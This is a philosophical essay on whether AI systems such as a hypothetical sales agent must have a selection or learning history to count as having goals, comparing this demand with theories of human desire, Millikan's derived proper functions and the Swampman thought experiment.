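# Whether Machines Must Show a Selection History for Their Goals When Humans Need Not

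## What it means to require a history for a goal

Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether AI systems have goals. One argument that they don't is that a state inside a system counts as a goal only if it came about in the right way, usually through selection or learning. Philosophers call this kind of requirement an etiological condition. Most theories of human desire do not mention the past, which has led to the complaint that critics unfairly hold machines to a requirement they would never apply to humans.

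In this dispute, a goal is an outcome that a system pursues. The system can be a human or a machine, and it need not be conscious.

Suppose a software agent, built on a language model, is working to bring a shop's monthly sales up to a target. It adjusts prices, finds a new supplier when the old one drops out, and resumes work after an interruption. A critic grants that the agent's behaviour is organised around the target, but asks where the target came from and what in the agent's past makes it a goal. Getting no good answer, the critic concludes that the agent has no goal. Nobody asks a football fan the same questions. She wants her local team to win on Saturday, so she reads the injury news, buys a ticket and shouts herself hoarse. If somebody asked where her goal came from, she could say only that her father took her to a match when she was six.

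Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, grants AI systems "acquired preferences" but denies them "inherent values", partly because natural selection never shaped them to survive, grow and reproduce. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on Aristotelian grounds. An oak grows because of its nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because somebody imposed that use on the wood, and the paper argues that AI objectives are like the bed's. On this view, a machine's goals have the wrong kind of history because their origin lies outside the machine.

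### Proper functions

The heart pumps blood, and it also makes a thumping noise. A doctor with a stethoscope may have more use for the noise, yet biologists say that the heart is for pumping. The selected-effects theory explains the difference by looking backwards. Hearts that pumped well kept our ancestors alive, which is why there are hearts today, and the thumping contributed nothing. As a schema:

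> Trait T has function F if selection preserved T because T caused F.

F is then T's proper function. Karen Neander gave a more exact definition in 1991, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) reprints. She defines an organ's function as doing whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the inclusive fitness of the organism's ancestors (roughly, their success in leaving descendants and helping relatives do so) and thereby caused natural selection of the genotype behind the organ.

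Defining function by history allows for malfunction. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we can call the gland defective. A theory that identified the gland's function with its present abilities would imply that the broken gland has no such function, and so that nothing is wrong with it.

The main rival to the selected-effects theory goes back to Robert Cummins and defines a part's function as its contribution to some complex activity of the whole system, whatever the part's past. *Rethinking Biological Functions* objects that an account based on causal roles cannot tell a function from a side effect, since both are causal roles. Neurons, for example, transmit signals but also give off heat. The remedy it offers is to count only effects that contribute to the organism's goals. This may be good enough for biologists, but it is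 less useful for explaining goals in terms of functions, unless there is a separate account of what a biological goal is.

Having a function is also not enough to have a goal. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that the heart can perform its function well or badly but is not an agent. He thinks that having a goal requires a particular kind of history of learning or selection, and he applies this requirement to every agent, whether organism or machine.

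### From functions to what a state is about

The fan's wish is about a team, and the agent's target is about sales. In philosophy, a state's content is what it is about, and teleosemantics is the family of theories in which content depends on functions. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, splits the standard version into the claims that biological functions ground representation and that a trait's history grounds its biological functions. Together, these claims imply that a state has its content because of its past.

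Philosophers who require a history do so mainly to explain how a representation can be wrong. Suppose a state in Joan's head represents whatever causes it. Cats usually cause it, but one evening a small fox does. On this crude causal theory, the state must have meant "cat or small fox" all along, so Joan made no mistake. The same reasoning turns any other mistake into a correct representation of something broader. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. A teleosemanticist can reply that the state has the function of responding to cats, because selection or learning preserved it for doing so, and that the fox set it off by accident.

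Suppose an AI sales agent cuts prices so far that the shop goes bankrupt. If a system's goal is whatever it brings about, bankruptcy was the agent's goal and it succeeded. To say that it failed, we need a standard that its behaviour did not meet, and a history of selection can supply one.

Philosophers disagree about whether a thing needs a history to have a function. Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay keep the link between content and function but drop the link between function and the past. For Schroeder, a thing has a function when some system now regulates it towards a certain result. For Nanay, a heart has the function of pumping if pumping would contribute to the organism's fitness, even if the heart cannot currently pump. Hundertmark argues that both proposals rely on dispositions in the parts of the brain that produce or use a representation, and that this leads to a dilemma. If the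 animal's actual body and surroundings help to fix those dispositions, an animal in bad enough conditions loses its mental contents, which is hard to believe. If the dispositions are instead those it would show under standard conditions, something must settle which conditions are standard, and the plausible candidates are design and past selection, which bring history back in. This is a strong argument against these two theories, but a weaker one against someone who never grounded content in functions.

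The critic's full argument against the sales agent is that a goal must have content, content requires a function, and a function requires a history of selection or learning. The critic claims that the agent has no such history and concludes that it has no goal. A philosopher can dispute any of these claims, but whether the agent lacks the history depends partly on how it was engineered.

### How a network gets its dispositions

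A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight, and the weights determine the network's output for any input. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), a training algorithm measures the network's error as a number, the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The usual method, gradient descent, moves each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss L, replacing w with w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the step size. A language model is first pre-trained to predict the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. At this stage it continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions. It is then fine-tuned on chosen examples of prompts with good responses, and after that on human rankings of its answers. In reinforcement learning, the system has no correct answer to copy. It produces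 an output and receives a numerical reward, and its weights are adjusted to make high-reward outputs more likely. Butlin stresses that in this kind of learning an output also affects what the system encounters next, so the system can learn to take a step that brings no immediate reward but makes a later one possible.

Heylighen thinks reinforcement learning is a form of selection. Following the psychologist B. F. Skinner, he treats it as a faster version of evolution's trial and error, in which successful responses become more frequent and unsuccessful ones die out. However, he objects to what the process selects for, because users and developers keep what is useful to them, whereas natural selection kept what survived.

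### Three questions to put to any such condition

"It needs the right history" can mean several quite different things. Three questions bring out which of them a critic has in mind.

A selection history could be required for each goal or only for the mechanism that forms goals. Natural selection never favoured a fan's wish for a particular team to win on Saturday. At most it favoured capacities for attachment and rivalry, from which the wish later grew. Similarly, training never rewarded an agent for pursuing the exact sales target it received in an instruction this morning, but it did reward taking up the tasks that users set. Both the fan and the agent can meet the requirement if a history for the mechanism is enough, and both have difficulty if each goal needs its own (though some theorists let a new state inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it). The same standard should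 therefore apply to both, because a critic who could consider the mechanism in the fan's case and the individual target in the agent's could reach whatever verdict he wanted.

Neander defines function in terms of genotypes and ancestors, which no machine has. But she offered the definition for physiology, and if it applied to everything with a function, it would also exclude most of what a person learns. Teleosemanticists have mostly accepted other kinds of history too. Ruth Millikan includes selection among culturally transmitted items, David Papineau includes learning, and Fred Dretske includes conditioning. Justin Garson would count a process in which some items last longer than others without any copying, which would include competition between connections in the brain. Millière and Buckner list a learning process alongside biological evolution as a source of functions, and add that the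 designers' intentions might be enough for some artificial systems.

Widening the list of processes that count does not settle every case. Gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight, while natural selection works on variants that arise regardless of their usefulness, and anyone who thinks this difference matters needs to say why. Timing can matter too. Penguins' ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but flippers are not for flying now, so some theorists hold that only recent selection determines a function. For a language model, that might mean treating the later stages of training as more important than pre-training. Dretske's own theory of agency narrows the list to learning alone. Daniel Dennett asked why evolution or design could not suffice as well. Butlin reports the obvious reply, that without the learning requirement thermostats and some plants would count as agents,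 but finds it unsatisfying as it stands.

Finally, someone who requires a history for a goal may regard it as part of what makes something a goal, or only as evidence that it is one. A burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical burn from a lamp is not a sunburn. The sun's role there is constitutive. A doctor who asks about yesterday's weather to decide whether a red patch is a burn at all is using history only as evidence, and the burn is still there if the patient has forgotten. A critic who takes history to be constitutive of goals must deny that anything without the right past has them, no matter how it behaves or what goes on inside it. If history is only evidence, other evidence could take its place.

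### Having a history and being able to show it

A system can have a history that nobody has checked, but it is easy to confuse having a history with that history being known. A well-known objection to teleosemantics, which Hundertmark attributes to David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, among others, starts from this difference. It holds that if content depends on the distant past, and the relevant past is unknown, then we cannot know what anybody thinks or wants.

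The usual reply compares mental states with water. People could recognise water long before anyone knew its chemical nature. Teleosemanticists likewise offer a theory of what mental states are, and do not claim that anyone must apply it to recognise one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Bill can think that Mavis knows it is Tuesday without thinking about the functions of Mavis's brain.

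The reply applies equally to machines and people. If a developer deletes the records of a training run, the network still has the same history. Someone who holds the constitutive view therefore cannot conclude from missing records that the network lacks a goal, only that we don't know whether it has one.

Demands for evidence of a history are a separate matter, and there may be a decent reason to demand less from humans. Humans share nearly all of their evolutionary past, so knowing that a stranger is human already tells you a good deal about how her motives arose. Two networks with the same architecture may have been trained very differently. But a developer can log every step of a training run, and nobody has such a log for a person.

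### What would make the charge true

Applying a condition to machines but not to humans is a double standard only if no relevant difference between machines and humans justifies it. This is true whether a critic or a single theory applies the condition.

A charge of inconsistency requires a single person who applies both standards. Suppose one philosopher says that content requires a history of selection, and another says that desiring something is just being disposed to bring it about. The machine fails by the first philosopher's theory and the fan passes by the second's, but neither philosopher has been inconsistent. A survey of the field that found a history requirement in the chapter on machines and none in the chapter on desire would show only that philosophers disagree.

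A strict theory can still be fair. Some philosophers accept that an exact duplicate of a person, formed by chance and so without a past, would want nothing. This may be hard to believe, but they apply the same condition to humans and machines, so the objection has to be that the condition itself is wrong.

A critic could still justify the different standards by pointing to a relevant difference between humans and machines. Heylighen's reason for counting evolution but not training is that organisms constantly rebuild and maintain themselves, and die if they stop, while AI systems do nothing similar. This difference is real, but we can test whether it matters for having goals by finding a human case where the supposedly crucial feature is missing and checking whether the critic still accepts that the person has the goal. If so, the feature isn't necessary for having a goal, and the critic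 needs another reason to deny that the machine has one.

Even a proven double standard would not show that machines have goals. The critic could restore consistency by becoming stricter about people.

### The wider complaint about unfair tests

The suspicion that machines face tests from which humans are exempt is older than the argument about goals. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, raised it against several popular criticisms of deep neural networks. He used "anthropofabulation", a term he had coined for research on animals, which means scoring a nonhuman against an inflated picture of what humans can do. Critics complain that networks need vastly more examples than children, and Buckner replies that they have miscounted the child's examples. People ordinarily count ten minutes with a new toy as one example, but the total might fairly be tens of thousands if it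 includes every separate view of the toy and the brain's replay of those views in sleep and daydreams.

Buckner also warns against the words "real" and "genuine", because critics can use them to make a standard stricter whenever they like. One group of critics held that "real" learning requires the learner to give demonstrations that appeal to formal definitions. Buckner points out that, by this standard, children do not really learn to walk. Anyone who says that the sales agent lacks a "genuine" goal must likewise explain what "genuine" adds.

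Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that researchers interpret test results differently for people and for language models. Psychologists who test people accept that a nervous student can score below their real ability and that a cheat can score above it. Researchers who test language models allow almost only for scores that overstate ability. In one study, people beat language models at grammatical agreement across nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few worked examples, they did as well as the humans or better. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) considers two ways to correct such an imbalance, discounting some of the machines' errors and counting more of the humans'.

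The most recent general statement is Millière and Buckner's 2026 survey. They write that performance is at best defeasible evidence of ability, and that both failures and successes can mislead.

The evidence of bias in scoring concerns how well a system performs, but an etiological condition is about the system's history. The sales agent could double its performance tomorrow without changing its past. The evidence therefore makes it reasonable to look for bias here, but it does not establish any.

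In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) bring the charge against the requirement of a history. They argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, and they ask critics to check first whether their objections would also count against ordinary humans. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) criticizes their programme but agrees that traditional philosophical views contain anthropomorphizing assumptions.

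Cappelen and Dever start from two familiar sources of aims. Evolution gave the heart its aim, and a designer gave the orange juicer its aim. Neither model fits ChatGPT, because it has no ancestors and no designer chose its final weights. They therefore propose that an aim can come from any developmental history that keeps or discards features according to a standard of success, as training does. They call a concept of aim "unacceptably anthropocentric" if it lets evolution's feedback create aims but not training's.

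Cappelen and Dever concede more to the critic than their tone suggests. They accept the demand for a history and offer training as a way to meet it. They also start from the premise that language models plainly have aims, which the critic rejects, and then look for something in the models' past that could account for those aims. Their argument works best against someone who thinks feedback creates aims in evolution but ignores the same feedback in training. Heylighen accepts the feedback in both cases and objects to what it rewards. To answer him, Cappelen and Dever would have to show that selection for being useful to others can ground a goal as well as selection for staying alive can.

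## A fan's wish that a team win: human desires that were never selected

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Ben, who wants the Columbus Blue Jackets to succeed. His desire is intrinsic, meaning that he wants their success for its own sake and not to win a bet or please anyone. *Desire* adds that such a desire is certainly not a result of the innate structure of Ben's mind. The Blue Jackets are an ice hockey team that played its first season in 2000, so none of Ben's distant ancestors can have left more children by wanting them to win.

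If every goal needed its own history of selection, Ben's wish that the team win would not be a goal. Hardly anyone would accept that, so his case is a good test of what theories of human desire require.

### What the theories of desire require

Here are the main theories, in formulas close to the encyclopedia's. The letter p stands for the outcome, in this case that the Blue Jackets succeed.

| Theory | To desire p is … |
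| --- | --- |
| Action-based | to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring about p |
| Pleasure-based | to be disposed to enjoy its seeming that p and to dislike its seeming that not-p |
| Good-based | to believe that p is good or, in another version, for p to appear good to you |
| Attention-based | to be disposed to keep noticing reasons to have p, or reasons to avoid not-p |
| Learning-based | to use representations of p to drive reward-based learning |
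| Functionalist | to be in an inner state that plays enough of the causal roles typical of a desire for p |
| Interpretationist | to behave, as a whole creature, in enough of the typical ways that others can legitimately interpret you as desiring p |

The action-based theory has the most supporters. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, call it the main dogma of the subject and complain that philosophers since Hume have mostly assumed it rather than defended it in detail. The theory fits Ben a little awkwardly, because a fan can do almost nothing about the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar case of someone who wants a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. A defender of the theory can say that such a person only has a wish, or that they are disposed to act but have no way to do so. The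 second answer suits Ben better. He would presumably help if he thought he could, and some fans wear the same unwashed jersey throughout the play-offs because they half believe that it works.

Pleasure-based theories have trouble with desires that depend on uncertainty. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies imagines Charlotte, who wants to see an obscure sport again only as long as she doesn't know whether she will get the chance. She isn't disposed to be pleased on learning that she will, because by then she has lost interest. Smithies therefore defines desire by the pleasure you take in an outcome when you imagine it.

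None of these formulas refers to the past. If Ben now has the right dispositions, he wants the Blue Jackets to succeed, however he got those dispositions. This is true even of Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory, which requires only that the thought of the team's success now drives Ben's learning. An innate desire could do that as well as an acquired one.

Every formula for desire contains p, the thing desired, so a further theory has to explain what makes Ben's state about the Blue Jackets and not about the weather in Ohio. A philosopher could combine the action-based theory of desire with a teleosemantic theory of content, which would require a history. Other theories of content need no history. "Success semantics", for example, identifies what a desire is for with the outcome that typically results from it and makes it go away. So the fact that theories of desire don't mention the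 past is weaker evidence of a double standard than it first appears.

### The tennis player who is disposed to double-fault

One variant of the action-based theory of desire refers directly to the past, and it handles well a counterexample that Dennis Stampe raised against the usual version. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and this belief disposes him to serve that way. He is therefore disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, even though he strongly wants to avoid one.

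Ruth Millikan in 1984 and David Papineau in 1987 proposed that a desire is a state with the function of bringing about the desired outcome. The player's belief may cause double faults, but causing them isn't its function. As Kingsbury explains in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Millikan holds that beliefs have the function of taking part in inferences that help to satisfy desires and lead to further beliefs. If this belief performed that function, the player would serve differently.

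The theory also allows a desire to fail. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Millikan (2021) compares desires with blueprints. She says the function of desires is to get themselves realised, though this may not happen very often.

Since Millikan defines functions by their history, her theory of desire is historical. However, Stampe's example can be explained without that history. Lauria and Deonna describe a similar case from Warren Quinn, in which a man switches on every radio he comes across but sees no good in doing so. Good-based theorists conclude that he doesn't desire to turn on radios, because a desire involves seeing something good in its object. The same reasoning applies to the tennis player, to whom a double fault does not look good, and it doesn't depend on his past. (Stampe himself held a good-based theory.) The function theory also faces the problem that a belief that something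 is good might have the function of moving people to act, which would make it hard to tell from a desire. The argument about content and error is a better reason to bring in history.

### How a new desire gets its function

On the simplest function theory, a desire's content is whatever the desire has the function of bringing about, and its function depends on what earlier desires of the same type did. Kingsbury points out that a desire nobody has had before would then have no content, and this would include the first Blue Jackets fan's wish that the team win.

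Millikan avoids this by allowing functions to arise in two ways. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives a rough definition of both. An item can have function F because it is a copy of earlier items that did F, and it exists because they did F. It can also have function F because it was produced by a device that has F as a function in the circumstances, and that normally achieves F by producing items like this one. The second kind is called a derived proper function.

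A photocopier's function is to copy whatever page you put in. Millikan calls this a relational function because it specifies a relation between input and output rather than a particular pattern of ink. Once you put in your tax return, the machine has the function of producing that pattern, even if no photocopier has produced it before. An animal example in Millikan's *Biofunctions* (2021) is closer to Ben's case. A baby sea otter learns what to eat through a mechanism that disposes it to eat whatever its mother eats. If she eats sea urchins, the pup acquires a state with the derived function of getting it to collect and eat sea urchins. If she eats abalone, the same kind of mechanism produces a different state with a different derived function.

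Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, turns this into an exact definition. Let M be a mechanism and D something it produces. D has F2 as a derived proper function if and only if:

- M has both F1 and F2 as proper functions;
- M performs F2 by first performing F1;
- M produced D in a way that approximates the way it normally performs F1.

The second condition stops a product from inheriting all of its producer's functions. Blood carries both oxygen and hormones, but it doesn't carry one by carrying the other, so neither activity passes its function to the other.

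To apply the definition to Ben we need a mechanism. Suppose that natural selection favoured one that gave children the loyalties of the people who raised them, because people who wanted the same things more often achieved them and did better as a result. Suppose too that Ben's father is a Blue Jackets fan. Then:

1. The mechanism M has the relational function F1 of producing in a child a state that corresponds to whatever outcome the child's carers want. It has the further function F2 of bringing that outcome about.
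2. Ben's father wants the Blue Jackets to succeed. Given this input, F1 becomes the function of producing in Ben a state that corresponds to their success, and F2 becomes the function of bringing their success about.
3. M performs F2 by first performing F1, since it works through what the child goes on to do.
4. M produced Ben's state D in roughly its normal way, during years of watching games with his father.
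5. D therefore has the derived function of bringing about the Blue Jackets' success, and on the function theory it is a desire for that success.

The phrase "corresponds to" in the first step needs spelling out. As Kingsbury notes, derivation alone doesn't explain why the mechanism should produce precisely this state in these circumstances. Millikan's answer is that inner states map systematically onto states of the world, as the angle of a honeybee's dance maps onto the direction of nectar. To have a state that maps onto the team's success, Ben needs a concept of the team, which he can get through a separate derivation. Roloff gives the example of someone who hears about democracy for the first time. A mechanism for forming concepts then has the function of producing a concept of democracy, and that concept has the derived function of collecting and storing information about democracies.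 Ben's concept of the Blue Jackets could arise in the same way and then be used in forming his desire. Millikan allows such derivations to nest to any depth.

It doesn't matter that Ben has no effect on the score. A mechanism must have performed its function sometimes in the past, but it can do so rarely. Millikan mentions a rumoured ability of human babies to hibernate instantly in very cold water. Even if this ability saved few babies, it has a function if those were enough to fix the genes behind it.

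Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, lists two further sources of functions: the selection of traits that people hand down culturally and the selection of neural connections within a single life. Neither fits Ben's case well. Parents do hand down their teams, and the habit may last because of some effect it has, but that effect is more likely to be pleasant evenings together than victories. Ben's loyalty would then have the function of producing pleasant evenings, which is the wrong content for a wish that his team win.

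Selection within a life has a similar problem. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One connection in its brain makes it eat when it sees red, and another makes it eat when it sees blue. Eating red things brings a reward, so the brain keeps the first connection and loses the second. They conclude that the surviving connection has the function of causing feeding, and that its activity represents something edible. That connection survived because of what it caused, but Ben's wish has never caused a win, so no such feedback can have preserved it for producing wins.

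Ben more likely came to care about the team by association. Schroeder thinks that an infant comes to want its mother's presence for its own sake because it so often precedes a full stomach and a dry bottom. For Ben, wins may have preceded treats and his father's good mood. Garson and Papineau concede that associative learning doesn't select connections for their effects, because neurons that fire together become connected whatever the outcome. They use derived functions to explain what such learning produces, so even they would probably have to rely on Millikan's derivation for a desire like Ben's.

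Of the theories of desire discussed here, the function theory requires the most history, but it requires a history of selection only for the system that forms desires. An individual desire only needs to come from that system in roughly the normal way. Roloff states that an item can have a derived function even if neither it nor its ancestors went through any rounds of selection.

### Objections to derived functions

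In a passage that Roloff quotes, Justin Garson complains that it is inelegant for Millikan to deny functions to things that don't reproduce and then use a second distinction to give them functions after all. Roloff replies that derived functions are only redescriptions of relational ones. Millikan's example is an adding machine, which returns 237 on one occasion and 257,000 on another but does the same thing both times, which is to give the sum of the numbers you enter. Some mechanisms plainly have the function of producing a relation, so derived functions follow without any new principle.

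This is a good reply. Millikan holds that when a chameleon turns brown to match a log, the brown has no function by itself, because the function belongs to the match between skin and background. By the same reasoning, Ben's desire has no function apart from the mechanism that produced it and the input that mechanism received. Asking for the desire's own selection history would be as misplaced as asking when evolution selected that particular brown.

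Garson also doubts that derivation can account for a wide enough range of contents. A bee can indicate a new location by changing the angle of its dance, but no variation on the dance will ever be about communism. Garson is right about bees, but the mechanisms by which people form concepts take almost anything as input.

Mihnea Capraru objects that the theory lacks unity, since direct functions rest on natural selection and derived ones on the activity of some mechanism. Roloff answers that the same history of selection lies behind both. In *Teleological functional explanations*, Capraru proposes adding a clause about contributing to a goal. Whatever its merits in biology, this clause would make the explanation circular for anyone who hopes to explain goals by functions.

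*Purposes, Parts, and Persons* accepts that intentions, and the neural mechanisms behind them, plausibly have proper functions, but denies that intentions are purposeful only because of those functions. The same could be true of Ben's desire. The derivation shows that his desire can meet the historical condition, but not that it must do so to be a desire.

### Does every desire pass?

Some states do lack a function. Roloff notes that a new trait that no evolved mechanism produced has no function, and neither does anything it produces. The tennis player's disposition to double-fault out of fear of double-faulting also lacks one, as far as anyone knows, because no mechanism has the function of turning that fear into double faults. An urge caused by a random brain injury would probably lack one too.

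A hockey fan's wish that a team win probably meets Millikan's definition. We can't be more certain, because the definition requires only that the mechanism worked in approximately its normal way, and Millikan doesn't specify how closely. The requirement has to be loose, because if every belief had to come about in a fully normal way, every belief would be true. She also counts the acquisition of harmful desires as a failure of the mechanisms involved, though the harmful desires are still desires. Almost any ordinary human desire therefore meets the definition, which seems right, since a theory of desire should include a fan's wish.

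The argument's weak point is the mechanism. Suppose it evolved to get children accepted by their group, and sharing the group's wishes was only a means. Ben's state would then have the derived function of getting him accepted, and we could no longer infer its content from its function without explaining why the Blue Jackets' success is the function that counts. In a similar example that Kingsbury reports from Papineau, a desire to eat something sweet has the function of getting you to eat something sweet, but also of getting you to take in sugar, raising your metabolic activity and ultimately passing on your genes. A theorist needs a principled way to choose which of these functions determines the desire's content.

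Nobody has established which description of Ben's mechanism is correct, or that there is a single mechanism, yet we agree that Ben wants his team to win. Philosophers start from his desire and then look for a history that would fit it. Cappelen and Dever reason in the same order about ChatGPT. They take it to have aims, then ask where those aims came from. A critic who objects to this reasoning about a machine needs a reason for allowing it about Ben. There may well be one, such as what we know about desire from having desires ourselves, but it wouldn't be a fact about Ben's history of selection.

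### Could a trained network claim the same derivation?

The derivation can also apply to nonliving things. Millikan illustrates it with office machines, and she designed the notion of a proper function to cover tools, words and customs as well as organs.

Suppose a shop's owner gives the agent a monthly sales target. Let M be whatever training built into the network for taking up users' tasks. F1 is the function of forming a state that corresponds to the target in the instruction, and F2 is the function of reaching that target. If the network formed such a state in roughly the way that training reinforced, the state has the derived function of bringing sales up to the owner's figure. It can have this function even though training never involved that figure, just as a fan's wish that the Blue Jackets win can have a derived function even though evolution never involved the team.

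A critic can challenge the premise that training gives M any function. Millikan's definition of a direct function requires copying, and training adjusts a network's weights without obviously copying anything. Garson and Papineau drop that requirement and count selection among things that merely persist. Without some limit, their view would give the pebbles on a beach the function of being hard, because hard pebbles outlast soft ones. They exclude pebbles because pebbles don't compete. How fast one erodes doesn't affect the others, whereas connections in a brain affect one another's chances of survival. A critic can therefore fairly ask whether the weights in M's network are more like the connections or the pebbles.

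The agent might also acquire functions through its makers. According to Millikan, things that people produce for a purpose have functions derived from that purpose, so the agent's state could inherit one from the engineers' intentions even if training gave it none. But a can opener gets a function in the same way and has no desires, so such a function isn't enough for a desire. On Millikan's theory, a desire must also model the outcome and combine with beliefs in practical reasoning. Whether anything in the agent does this depends on how the network works now, not on its history.

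A critic who holds the function theory can therefore still deny that the agent has a goal, by objecting to its training or inner workings. It isn't enough to say that nothing selected this particular sales target.

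## Swampman, a human duplicate without a past

If an evolved mechanism produced Ben's wish that the Blue Jackets succeed, the wish is at least a distant product of natural selection. To test how much the past matters, philosophers have imagined a person who is physically just like one of us but has no past.

The best-known version comes from Donald Davidson, who in 1987 imagined being replaced by a duplicate. Lightning strikes a dead tree near him in a swamp. His body breaks down into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, moves into his house and appears to write his philosophy articles. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson held that Swampman can't recognise anybody, because he has never met anybody, and that he has no thoughts and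 doesn't mean anything by the sounds he makes.

Davidson was writing about self-knowledge, not functions. He believed that our thoughts are about particular things partly because those things have affected us. If a certain thought is caused by sightings of the moon and little else, it is probably about the moon. This creates a puzzle, since people seem to know what they are thinking without looking into their past. Swampman illustrates the belief behind the puzzle, which implies that two physically identical people can think different things, just as a sunburn differs in cause from an identical burn made by a lamp. Davidson added in a footnote that an accidental or artificial origin does not permanently rule out thought, because Swampman only needs time to interact with the world. By that standard, a machine could come to have thoughts without having any ancestors.

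Ruth Millikan had imagined almost the same creature in 1984, and she too denied that it had beliefs, hopes or intentions. Her 1996 paper *On Swampkinds* explains how her reason differed from Davidson's. He cared about Swampman's missing personal development, while she cared more about its missing evolutionary past.

Critics of teleosemantics then used the example against it. Suppose the lightning copies Ben, and the copy checks the hockey scores, shouts at the television and sulks after a defeat. On the function theory of desire, Ben's wish for the Blue Jackets to win can get a derived function from the evolved mechanism that produced it, but no such mechanism produced anything in the copy. The theory therefore implies that the copy doesn't want the Blue Jackets to win, or anything else. The critics find this incredible and conclude that the theory is false. Hundertmark lists several complaints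 about the historical side of teleosemantics and considers Swampman by far the scariest.

This case is the most direct test of the charge of a double standard. Anyone who says a machine has no goals because nothing selected them has to say the same about Ben's copy. A critic who says the copy is different because he breathes, eats, heals and can die is relying on the fact that he is alive, and should drop the argument from history. Someone who treats history only as evidence of goals can accept that the copy has them, since his behaviour and brain are evidence enough.

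### Who accepts the verdict

In 1996, Millikan and Karen Neander both said plainly that Swampman has no mental states with content. Fred Dretske went further and denied that Swampman would be conscious. Butlin, who requires a history of learning or selection for agency, also accepts that Swampman has no such states. All four are consistent in that they apply the requirement of a history even to a duplicate of a human.

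David Papineau has changed his mind about Swampman more than once. In the 1990s he gave the then-standard reply that a powerful theory may overrule a few odd intuitions. In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman* (2001), he reports that a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, led him to abandon this reply by asking whether it would be all right to kill Swamppeople and eat them. Papineau answered that Swamppeople might still be conscious. Sundt-Ohlsen pointed out that most people think cows are conscious and eat them anyway. They think killing a human is different because humans make plans and form relationships, which a creature without representations cannot do.

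David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson had raised a similar problem about medicine. In their example, surgeons of the future replace a damaged part of a patient's brain with a silicon implant, which lets her again form beliefs that the damage had prevented. By mistake, the surgeons use a replica of the intended implant that had assembled itself by chance in the laboratory overnight. It would be absurd for the patient to complain that her implant lacks a history of selection.

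Papineau argued in 2001 that we care about what mental states do, whatever kind of state does it. If you were dying of thirst in an alien desert and found a pool of something that looked, tasted and refreshed like water, you would drink it even though it wasn't H2O, but that wouldn't show that water isn't H2O. Similarly, we would care about Swamppeople because their inner states play the role of beliefs and desires, even if selected states play that role in the real world. Whether we should also *call* those states desires depends on what the word refers to. Swampman has no desires if "desire" always names the kind of state that plays the role in our world, but he does have them if it names whatever plays the role in the situation under discussion. Papineau thought that teleosemantics was compatible with either reading.

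By 2022 Papineau had settled on the first option. He now says that Swampman "definitely wouldn't represent", because words like "belief" name a kind of state constituted by a history of selection.

### Millikan's two arguments

Millikan begins by asking whether the dispute is only about words. William James described some campers who argued about whether a person who walks round a tree also goes around a squirrel that keeps turning to face him. He does in one sense and doesn't in another, which should settle the argument. Swampman has some of the usual features of a thinker, such as the wiring, but lacks others, such as the evolutionary past, so perhaps we could say that he thinks in one sense and not in another.

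One of her answers is about what a science can generalise over. She defines a real kind as a group whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that we can learn about the rest by studying a few. A student who dissects one frog learns about frogs in general, because frogs copy their genes from a common stock and selection weeds out most harmful changes. Gold is a real kind because of its inner constitution. Davidson and Swampman briefly form a kind like gold, and Davidson and you belong to a kind like the frogs, but no kind includes both you and Swampman. We can still predict that Swampman has a salivation reflex, because humans generally have one, so Davidson probably does, and so does his replica. But this is only a logical inference, since nothing about the human species caused Swampman to have the reflex.

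She concludes that because Swampman belongs to no biological group, he is neither tall nor short, strong nor weak, and no part of him works properly or improperly. If his brain would make good soup, making soup is as much its function as thinking. She also holds that an activity with no purpose isn't thinking.

This explains well enough why human psychology, as the study of one species, would leave Swampman out, but it is a weaker reason for saying that he wants nothing. If desire belonged to the history of a single species, an intelligent alien that evolved on another planet would have no desires either. Millikan's theory of functions allows the alien to have desires, since it would have its own history of selection.

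Her other argument, which is harder to answer, is that Swampman's current dispositions don't settle what his thoughts are about, because it is unclear which responses count. His actual responses are too few, since he may never use his idea of molybdenum. Some will also be mistakes, as when he sees a woman in the garden, takes her for his wife and never learns that she was his wife's sister. So we have to add the responses he *would* make in other situations, and we need some way to limit those situations. Without a limit, they would include mistaking a stranger in Australia for his wife, or mechanical rabbits in a theme park for real ones. We could let him use glasses, but it is unclear whether we could also let him use an electron microscope.

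Millikan answers the natural reply that only normal conditions count by asking which conditions are normal for Swampman. We can identify Davidson's normal conditions by looking at those in which he learned to tell one thing from another, but Swampman never learned anything. She admits that this places the burden of proof on her opponents, and invites them to state a principle that would pick out the right situations.

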